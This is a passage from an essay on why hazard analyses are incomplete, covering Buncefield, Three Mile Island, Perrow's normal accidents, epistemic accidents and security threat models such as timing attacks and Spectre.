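People can make mistakes even in a finite search. *OHA of a Pressure Tank*, a textbook chapter on Ladkin's method, analyses a different tank, in which steam and a hydrocarbon react under pressure. The tank has two vents, but at first nothing opens them when the pressure rises. To prevent a rupture, the author adds controls. When a sensor detects too much pressure, a computer opens one vent, and a warning light tells an operator to open the other. The author then breaks each causal link in turn, checks whether a vent still opens, and concludes that no single failure can defeat the protection. But the same sensor triggers both the computer and the light, so both vents stay shut if it fails to respond.

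Ladkin's bus example contains a smaller slip. He identifies a device that is not attached to the bus as hazardous and notes that his vocabulary can already express this, but he omits it from his final list. He may have meant to include it under devices that have lost their "integrity", though he does not say so.

Both analyses are explicit enough for a reader to find the problem in minutes, which is an advantage over an informal list. The enumeration could also be left to a computer. *How to Prevent Disasters* (Jackson, 2010) does this for a door interlock, a problem taken from Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*. A door covers a live power source, and opening the door must cut the power. Jackson wrote down the requirement (nobody touches the source while it is live), his assumptions about the door, the sensor, the switch and the people, and what the controller was to do. He then used a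 program called Alloy to search for a case in which all the assumptions held, the controller behaved as specified and someone still touched a live source.

Alloy found a counterexample. Jackson had forgotten to specify the initial conditions, so the power could be on and exposed from the start. After he corrected this, Alloy found another, in which someone touches the source immediately after opening the door, before the controller has cut the power. Jackson removed this case by assuming that nobody touches the source within one step of opening the door. Alloy then found no more counterexamples.

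The second correction moved a hazard from the analysis to the assumptions without changing the door. An engineer has to check whether the assumption is true by testing a real switch and opening the door quickly. Jackson's slides also include a story about an early microwave oven whose owners used to defeat the interlock, point the oven at a plate of eggs and watch them explode. His model doesn't cover this because it assumes that the sensor stops reporting a closed door when someone opens it.

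This work was behind the dispute in which Jan Sanders, using Ladkin's method, found features that Jackson had missed. Jackson opened the discussion on a safety mailing list in October 2010, under the heading "software hazard analysis not useful?". It would be unwise to rank the methods on Sanders's result, because the evidence for it is a short account by Ladkin, who does not name the features and was promoting the method that came out best. Jackson would probably not be surprised that his analysis had gaps. His slides list reasons why an analysis might find no flaws, including wrong assumptions, missing phenomena, a badly expressed requirement, a search that was too small and, last on the list, a system that is actually safe.

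### Why sound methods give different lists

Two analyses can each be complete in their own frames and still produce different lists. The fault tree for the original tank gives five cut sets, and the grid gives twelve cells. Some of the difference comes only from how they sort accidents. "The pressure switch and the timer both stick" and "the pump runs on after the tank is full" describe many of the same accidents, but the first sorts them by broken parts and the second by command. Other differences are in what the lists cover. Only the fault tree includes a tank that fails by itself, because no command is involved, and only the grid includes the fitter, because no part is broken.

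An analyst's theory of how accidents happen influences which causes she looks for. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) argues that losses increasingly come from interactions among components that all work as designed, and from flawed requirements and management decisions. If so, a complete list of component failures covers a shrinking share of the causes of losses.

These differences posed a problem for the standard definition of risk. Kaplan and Garrick had defined risk in 1981 as a set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Under this definition, if each method yields its own set of scenarios, the same tank has a different risk for every method. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001) discuss this in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, in connection with Haimes's method of describing one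 system from several perspectives. They consider it conceptually awkward but not a problem in practice. They remove the analyst's scenarios from the definition and propose that each problem has a "true" set of scenarios, which does not depend on the method. The set that a method produces approximates this true set.

Treating each list as an approximation of the true set of scenarios repairs the definition, because the tank has one risk again and two analysts with different lists can both be partly right about it. Relative completeness is then a property of the approximation. But nobody has the true set to compare with, so an analyst cannot measure how good her approximation is, and a list that is complete in its own frame may still be a poor one. How much this matters in practice depends on how much the omitted scenarios contribute to the risk. An analyst can reduce the danger by using several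 frames, since the fitter and the rusty wall are each obvious in one frame and missing from another.

### Boundary, vocabulary and fit

An analysis that is complete relative to its boundary may still protect no one if the analysts drew the boundary in the wrong place. Jackson gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The manufacturer's 1983 fault tree left out the software, yet put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion. Analysts often have good reasons for a boundary. *OHA of a Pressure Tank*, for example, excludes sabotage to keep an exercise manageable. The exclusion must then be stated with the result, because readers can't tell from "no single failure can burst the tank" that sabotage was left out.

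The vocabulary may be unable to describe a failure that occurs inside the boundary. The tank chapter gives the example of a weak riveted joint, which could give way at a pressure the tank ought to withstand. The first vocabulary cannot describe this failure because the drawing shows no joints. *Objects, Properties, Relations, Assertions*, a companion chapter, treats the messages on a car's bus as sequences of zeros and ones. This makes the analysis much simpler, but it excludes the case in which a voltage is borderline and one device reads it as a one while another reads it as a zero. The chapter acknowledges such failures and deliberately leaves them for later.

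Analysts sometimes get a warning that their vocabulary is too poor. Martyn, a contributor to the mailing-list discussion of Ladkin's method, remarked that trying to formalise a system is likely to reveal parts that one cannot formalise, and that these show where knowledge is incomplete. Stuphorn got a similar warning when he could describe only a third of his own deviations. Analysts get this warning only if somebody has thought of the thing that the vocabulary lacks, so a team that never thinks of corrosion will not notice that it has no word for it.

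Finally, the built system may differ from the model. Jackson recalls the walkways that collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City in 1981. A beam that supported one walkway in the design supported two in the building, so even a faultless proof about the design would not have applied to the building. Differences between software and its design can be harder to see. Jackson's group examined the interlock on a treatment-room door at a proton therapy centre, where opening the door is supposed to stop the proton beam. The design showed a simple chain of events, but the group found that in the code the chain also ran through event logging, and that if logging failed, the software aborted the safety action. The centre also had a separate hardware safety system. Checking the design more thoroughly would not have exposed the fault, because the dependence on logging existed only in the code.

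## Kinds of unknown hazard

A hazard may be missing from a list because nobody has ever thought of it, because the analysts didn't ask the people who know about it, or because the analysts thought of it and decided it would never happen. The reason matters because it affects the remedy. If a supplier already knows about the hazard, for example, the analysts can ask the supplier and don't need a research programme. Writers on risk have proposed several ways of sorting such omissions. The explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, in December 2005 is a good case to test them on.

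### The explosion at Buncefield

The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a 2011 report by the site's two regulators, describes an accident that began on the evening of 10 December 2005, when petrol started to flow from a pipeline into Tank 912. At about 3 a.m. the tank's gauge stuck, so the staff in the control room couldn't see that the level was still rising. A separate switch should have stopped the flow once the tank was too full, but its test lever needed a padlock to keep it in the working position. The installers had left the padlock off, apparently because they thought it only prevented tampering. Petrol ran out of vents in the roof, and in the still air its vapour spread into a cloud about 360 metres across. At 6:01 a.m. the cloud exploded, injuring more than 40 people but killing nobody. The fire engulfed over 20 tanks and burned for five days.

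The depot's safety report did not include this explosion. *Atypical Accident Scenarios* (Paltrinieri, Øien and colleagues, 2013) reports that the worst case the analysts had identified was a pool of burning petrol.

### Who knew what

Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous at a news briefing in 2002, although engineers had used it since the 1950s (Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde, 2016). A known unknown is a gap that analysts know about. For example, they may know that a relief valve can stick but not how often. An unknown unknown is a hazard they don't know they are missing. Only unknown unknowns make a hazard list incomplete, because the sticking valve is already on the list.

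The same scheme allows for "unknown knowns", which researchers define in different ways. Amyotte, Margeson and colleagues, in *There is no such thing as a black swan process incident*, use Gowland's version, in which they are events that have happened but that people have forgotten, for instance because a company has lost its corporate memory. The risk researcher Terje Aven defines them as things that the analysts don't know but others do. His *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (2015) separates them from events unknown to everyone and from events that the analysts know about but judge too improbable to happen.

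Gowland includes dismissed scenarios among the unknown unknowns, while Aven treats them as a separate type. Aven's approach seems better, because someone who has dismissed a scenario doesn't need help imagining it. Dismissed scenarios also affect a completeness claim differently, because analysts may have considered every hazard and still be wrong to say that they have listed every hazard that matters.

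At Buncefield, people at the site lacked or ignored several pieces of knowledge, and they did so for different reasons:

| What the people at the site missed | Who knew before the explosion | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The switch would not work reliably without its padlock | The switch's supplier | Better communication |
| Clouds of petrol vapour had exploded at other depots | Specialists, and anyone who had read the accident records | More search |
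| Several tanks could burn at once, and the water used on the fire could carry pollution off the site | The site operator | An assessment of what the operator already knew |
| An explosion in the open could be this violent | Apparently nobody | New science |

The second item surprised the experts as well as the company. In a note to the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Explosion Mechanism Advisory Group report* (2007), the chairman recalls that the board first accepted the common view in British industry that the event was unprecedented, then learned of other explosions of large petrol clouds. Paltrinieri and colleagues report about one every five years at oil depots since the mid-1960s, including explosions of light fuels similar to petrol. But nobody seems to have investigated the earlier cases thoroughly. A search of the records would have put a vapour cloud explosion on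 the list but might not have shown how severe it could be.

The violence of the Buncefield explosion was hard to explain because most of the vapour cloud was in the open. Vapour explodes violently if a building confines it, or if the flame passes through dense pipework, which creates turbulence and speeds the flame up. There was little confinement or dense pipework at Buncefield. The board's advisers suspected that trees and undergrowth along a lane had acted like pipework, but they could not find one scenario that explained all the evidence. They thought a full explanation was unlikely without new experiments and theory.

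Sometimes, though, more search can itself produce new science. *Review of vapour cloud explosion incidents*, a later study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, systematically reviewed historical accidents and reached the new conclusion that a high proportion of large vapour cloud explosions happen in little or no wind. Someone who knew what to compare could therefore probably have found some of the missing knowledge in old records.

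*Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety* (Wortman and Kee, 2022) describes a clearer case of missing science at a nuclear plant in Texas. When the South Texas Project's first reactor shut down unexpectedly in December 1995, three of its 57 control rods stopped just short of the bottom, although the rods had passed their drop test after the last refuelling. Investigators found that fuel assemblies of a new design became prone to buckling after exposure to radiation. To explain how this stopped the rods, they had to work out how fluid slows a rod at the end of its fall, which nobody had studied before, at least in the academic literature.

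No meeting or literature search would have supplied that explanation. But the hazard itself was already known, because the operators' emergency procedure included a check that every rod was fully in. The design also had enough margin to keep the reactor safe with the rods slightly too high.

### Was it a black swan?

Nassim Taleb popularised the term "black swan" in a 2007 book. He defined it as an event that lies outside normal expectations, has an extreme impact, and seems explainable and predictable in hindsight. If such events are common, even a carefully made hazard list is a poor guide to the worst that can happen.

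Amyotte and colleagues deny that there are any black swans in the process industries, which include oil and chemicals. They argue that warning signs always precede a catastrophe and that a surprise reflects the observer's lack of knowledge. They also record little agreement about which accidents count as black swans. Murphy and Conner called the 2010 Macondo oil-well disaster one in 2012, then denied it a year later. Gowland denied that Buncefield was one, and Amyotte and colleagues say it was at most an unknown known, because similar explosions had already happened in Newark, New Jersey, in 1983, at St Herblain in France in 1991 and in Italy in 1995.

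Aven calls an extreme event a black swan if it is surprising relative to someone's knowledge, and he includes unknown knowns. Buncefield seems to qualify under this definition. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whose surprise counts. The people who wrote the depot's safety report had not expected the explosion. A specialist in vapour clouds might have, but its violence surprised the specialists too.

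Amyotte and colleagues weaken their thesis by allowing an exception where "knowledge deficiencies exist". Every surprise involves some deficiency of knowledge, so the exception leaves only their claim about warning signs. Their main case is a corroded pipe that burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, in 2012, after inspections and accidents elsewhere had given plenty of warning. They acknowledge that nobody had called that accident a black swan, so it is a poor test of the thesis. Dust explosions are a better example. In industry they nearly always travel slower than sound, and an engineer who consults only general sources might leave out the faster and more destructive kind, called a detonation. A more thorough search would show that researchers have produced dust detonations in laboratories, and under what conditions.

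### Ignorance or neglect

The choice of label also affects who gets blamed. "Black swan" suggests that nobody could have known about the hazard, while "unknown known" raises the question of why nobody looked. The regulators' report on Buncefield supports both descriptions. It identifies no new lessons about preventing major accidents, which a prosecutor could cite, but it also says the explosion was far more severe than anyone could reasonably have anticipated, which a company could cite to plead ignorance. These findings are compatible because the first concerns how the petrol escaped and the second concerns what the vapour did afterwards.

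In July 2010 a court fined five companies a total of about £4.35 million. The judge attributed the failings to slackness, inefficiency and a more or less complacent approach to safety. The gauge on the petrol tank had stuck intermittently since August 2005, and neither the site's managers nor the maintenance contractor had responded effectively. The burning pool in the safety report was reason enough to repair the gauge, whether or not anyone foresaw a vapour explosion, so on this evidence the gap in the list of hazards didn't cause the spill.

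The gap mattered more for people outside the site. The main explosion seems to have centred on the car parks between the depot and neighbouring offices, which were quiet early on a Sunday morning. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board said in its initial report in 2006 that the accident raised fundamental questions about building homes and businesses near such depots. A planner who knows only about the risk of a pool fire will probably allow offices closer to a depot than one who also knows that a vapour cloud can explode.

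### Atypical scenarios

Process engineers call accidents like Buncefield *atypical scenarios*. Paltrinieri and colleagues define these as scenarios that deviate from normal expectations or from the usual worst case. Common methods therefore fail to identify them, or analysts deliberately leave them out without a proper and transparent risk assessment. The definition covers both ignorance and neglect, and in both cases the fault lies in the hazard analysis, whereas the term "black swan" tends to imply that it lies in the nature of the event.

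Their other main example is the 2001 explosion of ammonium nitrate at a fertiliser factory in Toulouse, which killed 30 people. The worst scenario in the factory's safety reports was a fire in the store, although ammonium nitrate had caused many severe explosions several decades earlier.

For unknown knowns, Paltrinieri and colleagues propose DyPASI, a procedure in which analysts do an ordinary hazard analysis, then search past accidents and research for anything that doesn't fit it, and add what they find. Applying it to a depot like Buncefield, they identified the explosion that ordinary analysis had missed. This is weak evidence for the procedure, because the records they searched already included Buncefield. Their trial on pipelines for captured carbon dioxide is more informative, since that technology had little operating history. There they added a slow leak in which the gas, being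 heavier than air, collects near the ground and poisons or suffocates people. However, they drew on an existing study of carbon dioxide hazards, so others already knew of this hazard too. At best, such a procedure could make a list of hazards complete relative to the records.

One recommendation for unknown unknowns is to monitor the organisation, using indicators such as how often it reviews its safety reports and what fraction of past accidents those reviews consider. Poor scores may indicate that a site is likely to encounter an unforeseen hazard, but they don't identify the hazard.

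### When the concept is missing

Unknown hazards also differ in whether the analysts' model could represent them, which asking who knew about them doesn't reveal. Leong, Kelly and Alexander (2017), in *Incorporating epistemic uncertainty into the safety assurance of socio-technical systems*, use a common division between *aleatory* uncertainty, from randomness, and *epistemic* uncertainty, from lack of knowledge. Uncertainty about whether a sound valve will stick tomorrow is aleatory, and uncertainty about its true failure rate is epistemic. More testing will narrow the estimate of that rate, but it won't help if the model has no term for the fitter who works inside the pressure tank. Uncertainty about which kinds of things and events belong in the model is *ontological*. Risk analysts also use the broader term *completeness uncertainty* for doubt about what an analysis has left out, whether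 one more entry or a whole kind of thing.

Ontological uncertainty can exist even when someone knows what the analysis has left out. Everyone at the plant may have met the fitter, and a conversation would then fill the gap. Leong and colleagues imagine a meeting before a flight trial at which a junior engineer worries that the pilot's many tasks will be distracting, but says nothing because he isn't sure it matters. They drew up a checklist from the literature on more than 30 safety topics, and it includes distraction. Seeing the word might have given the engineer a reason to speak. Leong and colleagues warn users that the checklist is not complete.

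Asking people can't reveal hazards from things that don't exist yet. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) applies the term "ontological" to systems such as automatic emergency braking, whose surroundings change over time and can't be fully specified. Engineers designing such a system before electric scooters were common could have searched every record and consulted every expert and still had no entry for scooters in their hazard analysis. A completeness claim about an open environment therefore needs a date, and someone has to renew it.

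### Does the sorting work only in hindsight?

Tyson Browning, who studies project management, thinks people use the idea of unknown unknowns too freely. In *Looking in the right places to identify “unknown unknowns” in projects*, he claims that many of them, perhaps most, were knowable in advance. He writes that investigations of space shuttle disasters and train derailments commonly find that someone on the project had the key knowledge but it never reached the people in charge. He pairs each of six parts of a project (such as its goals, tools and organisation) with each of six factors that hide surprises (such as complexity and rapid change), which gives 36 places he suggests looking.

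A reader of Browning's article objected that this comes close to "predicting the past". After an accident, people easily assume that someone could have anticipated it because it happened. Browning conceded the danger but replied that in many cases some people did know the important facts at the time. That is a good reply where the knowledge can be dated to before the accident, as with the 1983 explosion at Newark, but it doesn't show that an analyst could have picked out the one relevant fact from everything else on record. Browning also gives no count in the article to support his "perhaps most", and investigators may find it easier to document a message that went astray than an idea that nobody had.

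The objection also applies to the typologies. Nobody can classify a hazard as unknown to everyone beforehand, because identifying it would make it known. This is not true of Aven's other two types. The switch's supplier could have told the installers about the padlock before the accident. Scenarios that analysts have judged negligible are even easier to classify in advance if the analysts wrote them down, because a second team can then check whether the reasons for rejecting them still hold.

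## Complex interactions and emergent behaviour

Analysts can identify every factor in an accident and still miss the accident, because each factor may be harmless except in combination with the others. FMEA is particularly prone to this because it examines components one at a time. Studying combinations as well would help, but there are a great many of them.

### Counting combinations

A system of 100 components has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. An analyst who spent five minutes on each would need about ten working weeks for the pairs and nearly seven years for the triples. If each component can fail in three ways, each triple has 27 cases, for a total of more than four million.

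Analysts can dismiss most combinations in groups. Suppose the 100 components form ten subsystems of ten that do not interact. Failures can then combine only within a subsystem, which leaves 450 pairs and 1,200 triples, less than 1% of the original number of triples. Analysts can also dismiss combinations as too improbable. If each component is independently out of order one day in a thousand, any given three will be out of order together on only one day in a billion. Analysts should be careful about dismissing all the triples this way, because on the same figures at least three of the 100 components will be out of order together about once in 18 years.

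These shortcuts fail if the components are less separate than they look. According to the NRC's 2016 history of the *Reactor Safety Study*, the fire at Browns Ferry affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. The cables served power, controls and instruments, so one fire reached systems that may look separate on a diagram. If a fire disables three components together on one day in a million, the estimate of one in a billion is too low by a factor of a thousand. The Lewis group had already criticised the reactor study over common causes of this kind. Duplicating a component doesn't help much if the same fire destroys the spare. Downer (2009) argues more generally in *When Failure is an Option* that regulators' reasoning about redundancy predicts its effects imperfectly.

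A fault in one component can go unnoticed for weeks until another component fails, so the chance that two faults are present at once depends on how soon people find them.

### Perrow's two dimensions

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems no amount of analysis will find all the dangerous combinations. In *Normal accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), he called the resulting accidents "normal", meaning that they follow from the character of the system, however rare they are.

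*Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia article by Perrow, describes two properties that make a system prone to such accidents. *Interactive complexity* is the potential for failures to affect each other in unexpected ways. It is high where parts sit close together, where one component serves several others, where there are feedback loops, and where operators get only indirect information. Systems with little of it are called "linear". *Tight coupling* means that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it, because the process allows no delays, has little slack and works in only one order.

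| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Tightly coupled** | A dam: a failure is easy to understand but hard to contain | A nuclear plant: a failure can be baffling and spread quickly |
| **Loosely coupled** | A post office: a failure is easy to understand and there is time to fix it | A university: surprises are common, but someone can replace an absent teacher |

Perrow argues that in a complex and tightly coupled system, small failures will eventually combine in a way that designers and trainers did not anticipate and that operators will not understand in time. Adding safety devices may not solve the problem, because they also add complexity. He thinks society should abandon, sharply scale back or redesign any such system that could kill hundreds of people at once.

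A web article, *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, argues that complexity and coupling do not produce accidents by themselves. A plant has both on every day that it runs safely, so something else must go wrong too. Anything possible will happen given enough time, so calling an accident "inevitable" means little without a rate. If 100 reactors each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident per year, the chance of at least one in 40 years would be about 33%.

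In 1981 Perrow forecast about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents in American nuclear plants within five years, but the forecast is hard to check because he did not define a near accident. In the encyclopedia article he grants that almost all systems that started out complex and tightly coupled have become less so, and that nuclear plants may in time become highly reliable. This greatly weakens the claim that accidents are inevitable, but it does less to show that a hazard list can be complete, because simplifying a design reduces the number of unforeseen combinations without identifying those that remain.

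### Three Mile Island, step by step

Perrow's model case is the accident at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, which began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. The reactor had two loops of water. The primary loop carried heat from the core to the steam generators, where the heat boiled water in the secondary loop to drive a turbine. A tank called the pressurizer regulated the pressure in the primary loop and had a relief valve on top.

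1. A faulty valve probably started the accident by letting water into equipment that purified the secondary water. The pumps in the secondary loop stopped, so the steam generators no longer received the water they needed to carry heat away.
2. Backup pumps should have taken over, but someone had closed two valves for a routine test and nobody had reopened them. The steam generators in this design could boil dry within two or three minutes.
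3. Pressure in the primary loop rose, the relief valve opened and the reactor shut down automatically. The core still gave off heat, as it does for some time after a shutdown.
4. The relief valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. The indicator in the control room registered only the signal sent to the valve, so it indicated that the valve was closed.
5. High-pressure pumps started automatically to replace the lost water. Steam was forming in the core, however, which pushed the level in the pressurizer up even as the core lost water. No instrument measured the level in the core directly. The operators' training had taught them not to let the pressurizer fill completely, so they cut the pumps back.
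6. About an hour into the accident, steam in the primary loop made the main coolant pumps vibrate, and the operators turned those off too. The fuel overheated and began to melt.

Over half the core melted. Perrow credits the insight that saved the rest to someone who arrived about two hours into the accident. The molten fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel, and the public received no significant dose of radiation.

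Perrow counts four failures, each easy to handle separately, three of which had happened before. But the industry trained its operators for accidents with one major cause, and he writes that the number of accidents with several causes is "nearly limitless". The operators kept explaining what they saw in terms they already knew. They read one temperature as 230 degrees, while a computer printout that came out about an hour late gave a far more alarming 285. Perrow suspects they misread the display because the higher figure did not fit their idea of what was wrong.

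### What earlier analysis had covered

People in the industry had come across almost every element of the accident before it happened:

| Element | Earlier knowledge |
|---|---|
| A small leak of coolant can damage the core | The *Reactor Safety Study* identified this in 1975 |
| The relief valve sticks open | It had failed at least 11 times at other plants |
| The pressurizer fills while the core loses water, and operators cut back the pumps | This happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and an engineer described it in a report |
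| Valves are in the wrong position | Operators expected this of one or two valves among the plant's one or two thousand |
| Blocked backup pumps, a stuck relief valve and reduced high-pressure pumps, all at once | Neither Perrow nor the NRC's history mentions an earlier analysis |

Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group, told the NRC's historians that, forty years later, no important accident sequence had turned up that the reactor study failed to capture. But according to the same history, the study contained no sequence in which operators misread a meter and turn off pumps they need. Both statements can be true only if "sequence" means something as broad as "a small leak damages the core". An entry that broad gives designers a reason to install high-pressure pumps, which Three Mile Island had, but no warning that the operators will cut them back.

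### Plain warnings

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, argues that even the Three Mile Island accident was not "normal" in Perrow's sense. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), he attributes it to management failures, above all failures to pass on information.

A good deal of evidence supports him. At Davis-Besse, the same kind of relief valve stuck open in September 1977 and the operators cut back the high-pressure pumps, but the reactor was running at only 9% power and they found the fault in time. An engineer from the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, investigated and wrote a memo recommending that other plants be warned. Colleagues pressed for months for an answer to it. Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had also worked out how a small leak could mislead operators into depriving the core of water. His report reached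 the NRC in November 1977 and the manufacturer the following April. No warning reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

Perrow knew all this but concluded the opposite. Plants were sending the NRC about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and he argues that people can identify the important ones only in retrospect. Some of the manufacturer's experts had also feared that leaving the pumps on would fill the pressurizer and damage the system. After the accident, the manufacturer told operators to leave them on. Within months this proved dangerous at another plant, and the manufacturer moved back towards its old instructions. The right response depends on which accident is under way, and operators may not know that until later.

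Hopkins seems to be right about this warning. Several engineers had recognised its importance in advance and one kept telephoning about it, so it was hardly lost among 2,000 others. In the previous section's terms, the way a small leak could mislead operators was an unknown known. Perrow's argument is stronger for warnings that nobody has singled out. But his own classification suggests that unforeseeable combinations cause few of the worst disasters. He does not count Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* space shuttle or the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as true system accidents, and describes all four as clearly avoidable.

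High-reliability theorists, another group of critics, emphasise training, learning from experience and a commitment to safety at every level of an organisation. They point to organisations that run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents. Perrow reports that Scott Sagan compared both theories with accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system and found high-reliability theory wanting. But Perrow is a party to the dispute, and a high-reliability theorist could reply that the same system has never had an accidental nuclear explosion. Even if the high-reliability theorists are right, their argument is about how often accidents happen. A list of hazards is still incomplete when a skilled crew catches a combination that no analyst listed, as the late arrival at Three Mile Island did.

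### Accidents in which no component fails

The accidents Perrow describes begin with failures, while Leveson's theory also covers accidents in which nothing fails, such as the pressure tank with the stronger pump. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she accepts that making components reliable, or planning for their failure, was enough to prevent accidents in fairly simple electromechanical systems, but she argues that it is not enough in complex systems that include software, people and organisations.

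NASA's Mars Polar Lander was probably lost in December 1999 because of an interaction between its leg sensors and its software. The sensors were supposed to detect touchdown so that the software could shut off the engines, but they could also give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. Engineers knew about this, but the software's requirements did not mention it. The software, which did what its requirements specified, most likely stored the false signal and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

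An FMEA that covers only component failures would miss this hazard. A study of all 4,950 pairs of components in a 100-component system would also miss it if it considered only pairs of failed components, because two components that work as specified can still be dangerous together. STPA is better suited to such cases because it examines control commands, such as "shut off the engines".

### False beliefs with good grounds

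In April 1988 a large section of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, killing a flight attendant. The designers had expected reinforcing straps in the fuselage to stop any crack from spreading far, so that the skin would open in a small flap and let the air out safely. Tests had supported this belief. But many small cracks along a row of rivets had joined up, and the tear did not stop at the straps.

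Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, uses this case to introduce the "epistemic accident", which happens because engineers held a false but reasonable belief. He disputes the idea that every failure implies an error that someone could, in principle, have foreseen. A mistaken theory about how something behaves is enough to cause an epistemic accident, even without complicated interactions between subsystems, and checking the hazard list against that theory will not expose the mistake.

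The Aloha case is less clear-cut than this suggests, because official investigators blamed the airline's maintenance programme for failing to detect the damage. The designers may have been reasonable to leave the hazard off their list, but an inspector could have found the cracks. Downer bases his general argument on the limits of tests and models, not on this one accident, but the extreme reliability of airliners is awkward for it. In *Rational Accidents*, he accepts that airliners are this reliable and concludes that such reliability ought to be impossible to achieve. In a separate paper on airframes, he argues that calculations of their reliability cannot work in principle but do work in practice, for reasons peculiar to aviation. One plausible reason is that manufacturers change their designs slowly and learn from millions of flights. A new kind of machine has no such record, so its engineers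 have had less chance to discover which of their reasonable beliefs are false.

### Weak and strong emergence

Engineers often call surprises like these emergent. *Emergent behaviour* is behaviour of a whole that is not apparent from its parts examined separately, and the term has a weak and a strong sense. Behaviour is weakly emergent if someone could in principle derive it from a full description of the parts and how they interact, but in practice nobody foresaw it. It is strongly emergent if nobody could derive it even from a perfect description and with unlimited computing power. (People also speak of emergent capabilities in AI models, usually without saying which sense they mean.)

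The rising pressurizer level at Three Mile Island was emergent only in the weak sense, because it followed from ordinary physics. Michelson had derived it more than a year before the accident. Anyone who compared the sensor's behaviour with the software's requirements could have derived the loss of the lander just as easily. No accident described here requires strong emergence, which is controversial even in philosophy, where the usual candidate is consciousness.

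Weak emergence is enough to argue that hazard lists are likely to have gaps, because a combination that nobody has worked out is missing from the list even if someone could have worked it out. Strong emergence would support the stronger claim that no analysis could find certain hazards. Without strong emergence, analysts can expect to find more combinations by simulating the whole system and testing it assembled. But a simulation, like a proof about a model, can miss hazards that its assumptions rule out. If Boeing's engineers had simulated the fuselage on the assumption that the straps stop every crack, the simulation would not have predicted the loss of the roof.

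## Why security engineering gave up claims of completeness

The accidents described so far were unintended, but security engineers have to protect systems against people who intend harm and can study the defences before they act. The engineers usually write a *threat model*, a statement of who might attack or misuse the system, by what means and with what aim. It serves the same purpose as a list of hazards, but a gap in it tends to be more dangerous.

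### Failures that an opponent chooses

Suppose a tank could burst in 100 equally likely ways, and the analysts have found and dealt with 99 of them. If bursts happen only by chance, the remaining way carries 1% of the original risk, which may well be acceptable. But a saboteur who finds the remaining way can burst the tank on the first attempt.

Security engineers also cannot dismiss combinations of independent faults as too improbable, because an attacker with access to the plant can disable three components in one evening.

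Past frequency is also a weaker guide in security than in safety. Burglars change their methods when people fit better locks, whereas a pipe corrodes at the same rate whether or not anyone has written a safety case about it. If few burglars have come through the window, the window may be secure, or the door may have been easier until now. An opponent who gets hold of the threat model can even see what the defenders have prepared for and look for attacks they left out.

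All this assumes a capable opponent with time to spare. Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that attackers can seldom adapt without effort or expense, and that realistic limits on their knowledge and resources make it useful to treat attacks as probabilities after all. A burglar who would need a month to find the flaw in one house will probably rob another. But if thousands of people want to break into a system, at least one of them is likely to spend the time needed to find a flaw.

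### Verified systems and the Orange Book

In the 1980s the US government hoped to deal with this problem through proof. In 1983 the Department of Defense published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover, which graded computer systems by how well they protected secrets. Few products ever reached the highest grade, A1. It required developers to write a mathematical model of the security policy and a formal specification of the design, and then prove that the specification obeyed the policy. A typical policy barred people cleared only for secret documents from reading top-secret ones. Developers also had to show that the code matched the specification, but an informal argument was enough.

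Security proofs in cryptography are also relative to a threat model. Herley's example is Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two people agree on a secret key over a line that others can listen to. Its proof assumes a certain mathematical problem is too hard for any eavesdropper to solve. If the assumption is true, an eavesdropper who has only the messages can't work out the key.

Such proofs can only establish completeness relative to a model, as researchers who use formal methods in security often acknowledge. *Bridging Threat Models and Detections* (2025), for example, presents a method for formally checking whether attack-detection rules match a diagram of how an attack could proceed. It warns that the guarantees depend on the diagram and that verification can't compensate for an incomplete one.

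### The clock outside the model

Computers often take slightly different times to process different inputs, and the time can depend on the secret key. Kocher's 1996 paper *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that an attacker who measured these times carefully might recover the entire key, often with little computation. The attack did not solve the hard mathematical problem, so the proof for Diffie-Hellman remained valid, but that proof assumes an eavesdropper who sees only the messages and cannot time the computation.

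Before Kocher's timing attack, the Orange Book already required developers of the highest-graded systems to look for covert channels, through which a program with access to secrets could signal them to one without access. Timing was a recognised way to do this. Kocher writes that people knew timing could leak keys but intuitively expected *unintentional* variation to reveal only a little. The attack therefore resembles the scenarios Aven describes as known but dismissed, rather than an unknown unknown.

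Kocher concluded that people should study any channel that can carry information out of a secure area. This is good advice, but it does not identify the specific channels. Cryptographers have since added time to some of their models and proved that the running time of particular programs does not depend on the key. In 2018 Kocher and other researchers disclosed Spectre, a group of attacks on processors that save time by guessing what a program will do next. A processor discards the work if it guessed wrong, but the discarded work leaves traces that affect later timings. Most of the earlier models did not represent discarded work, so a program with such a proof could still leak information.

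### Assuming breach

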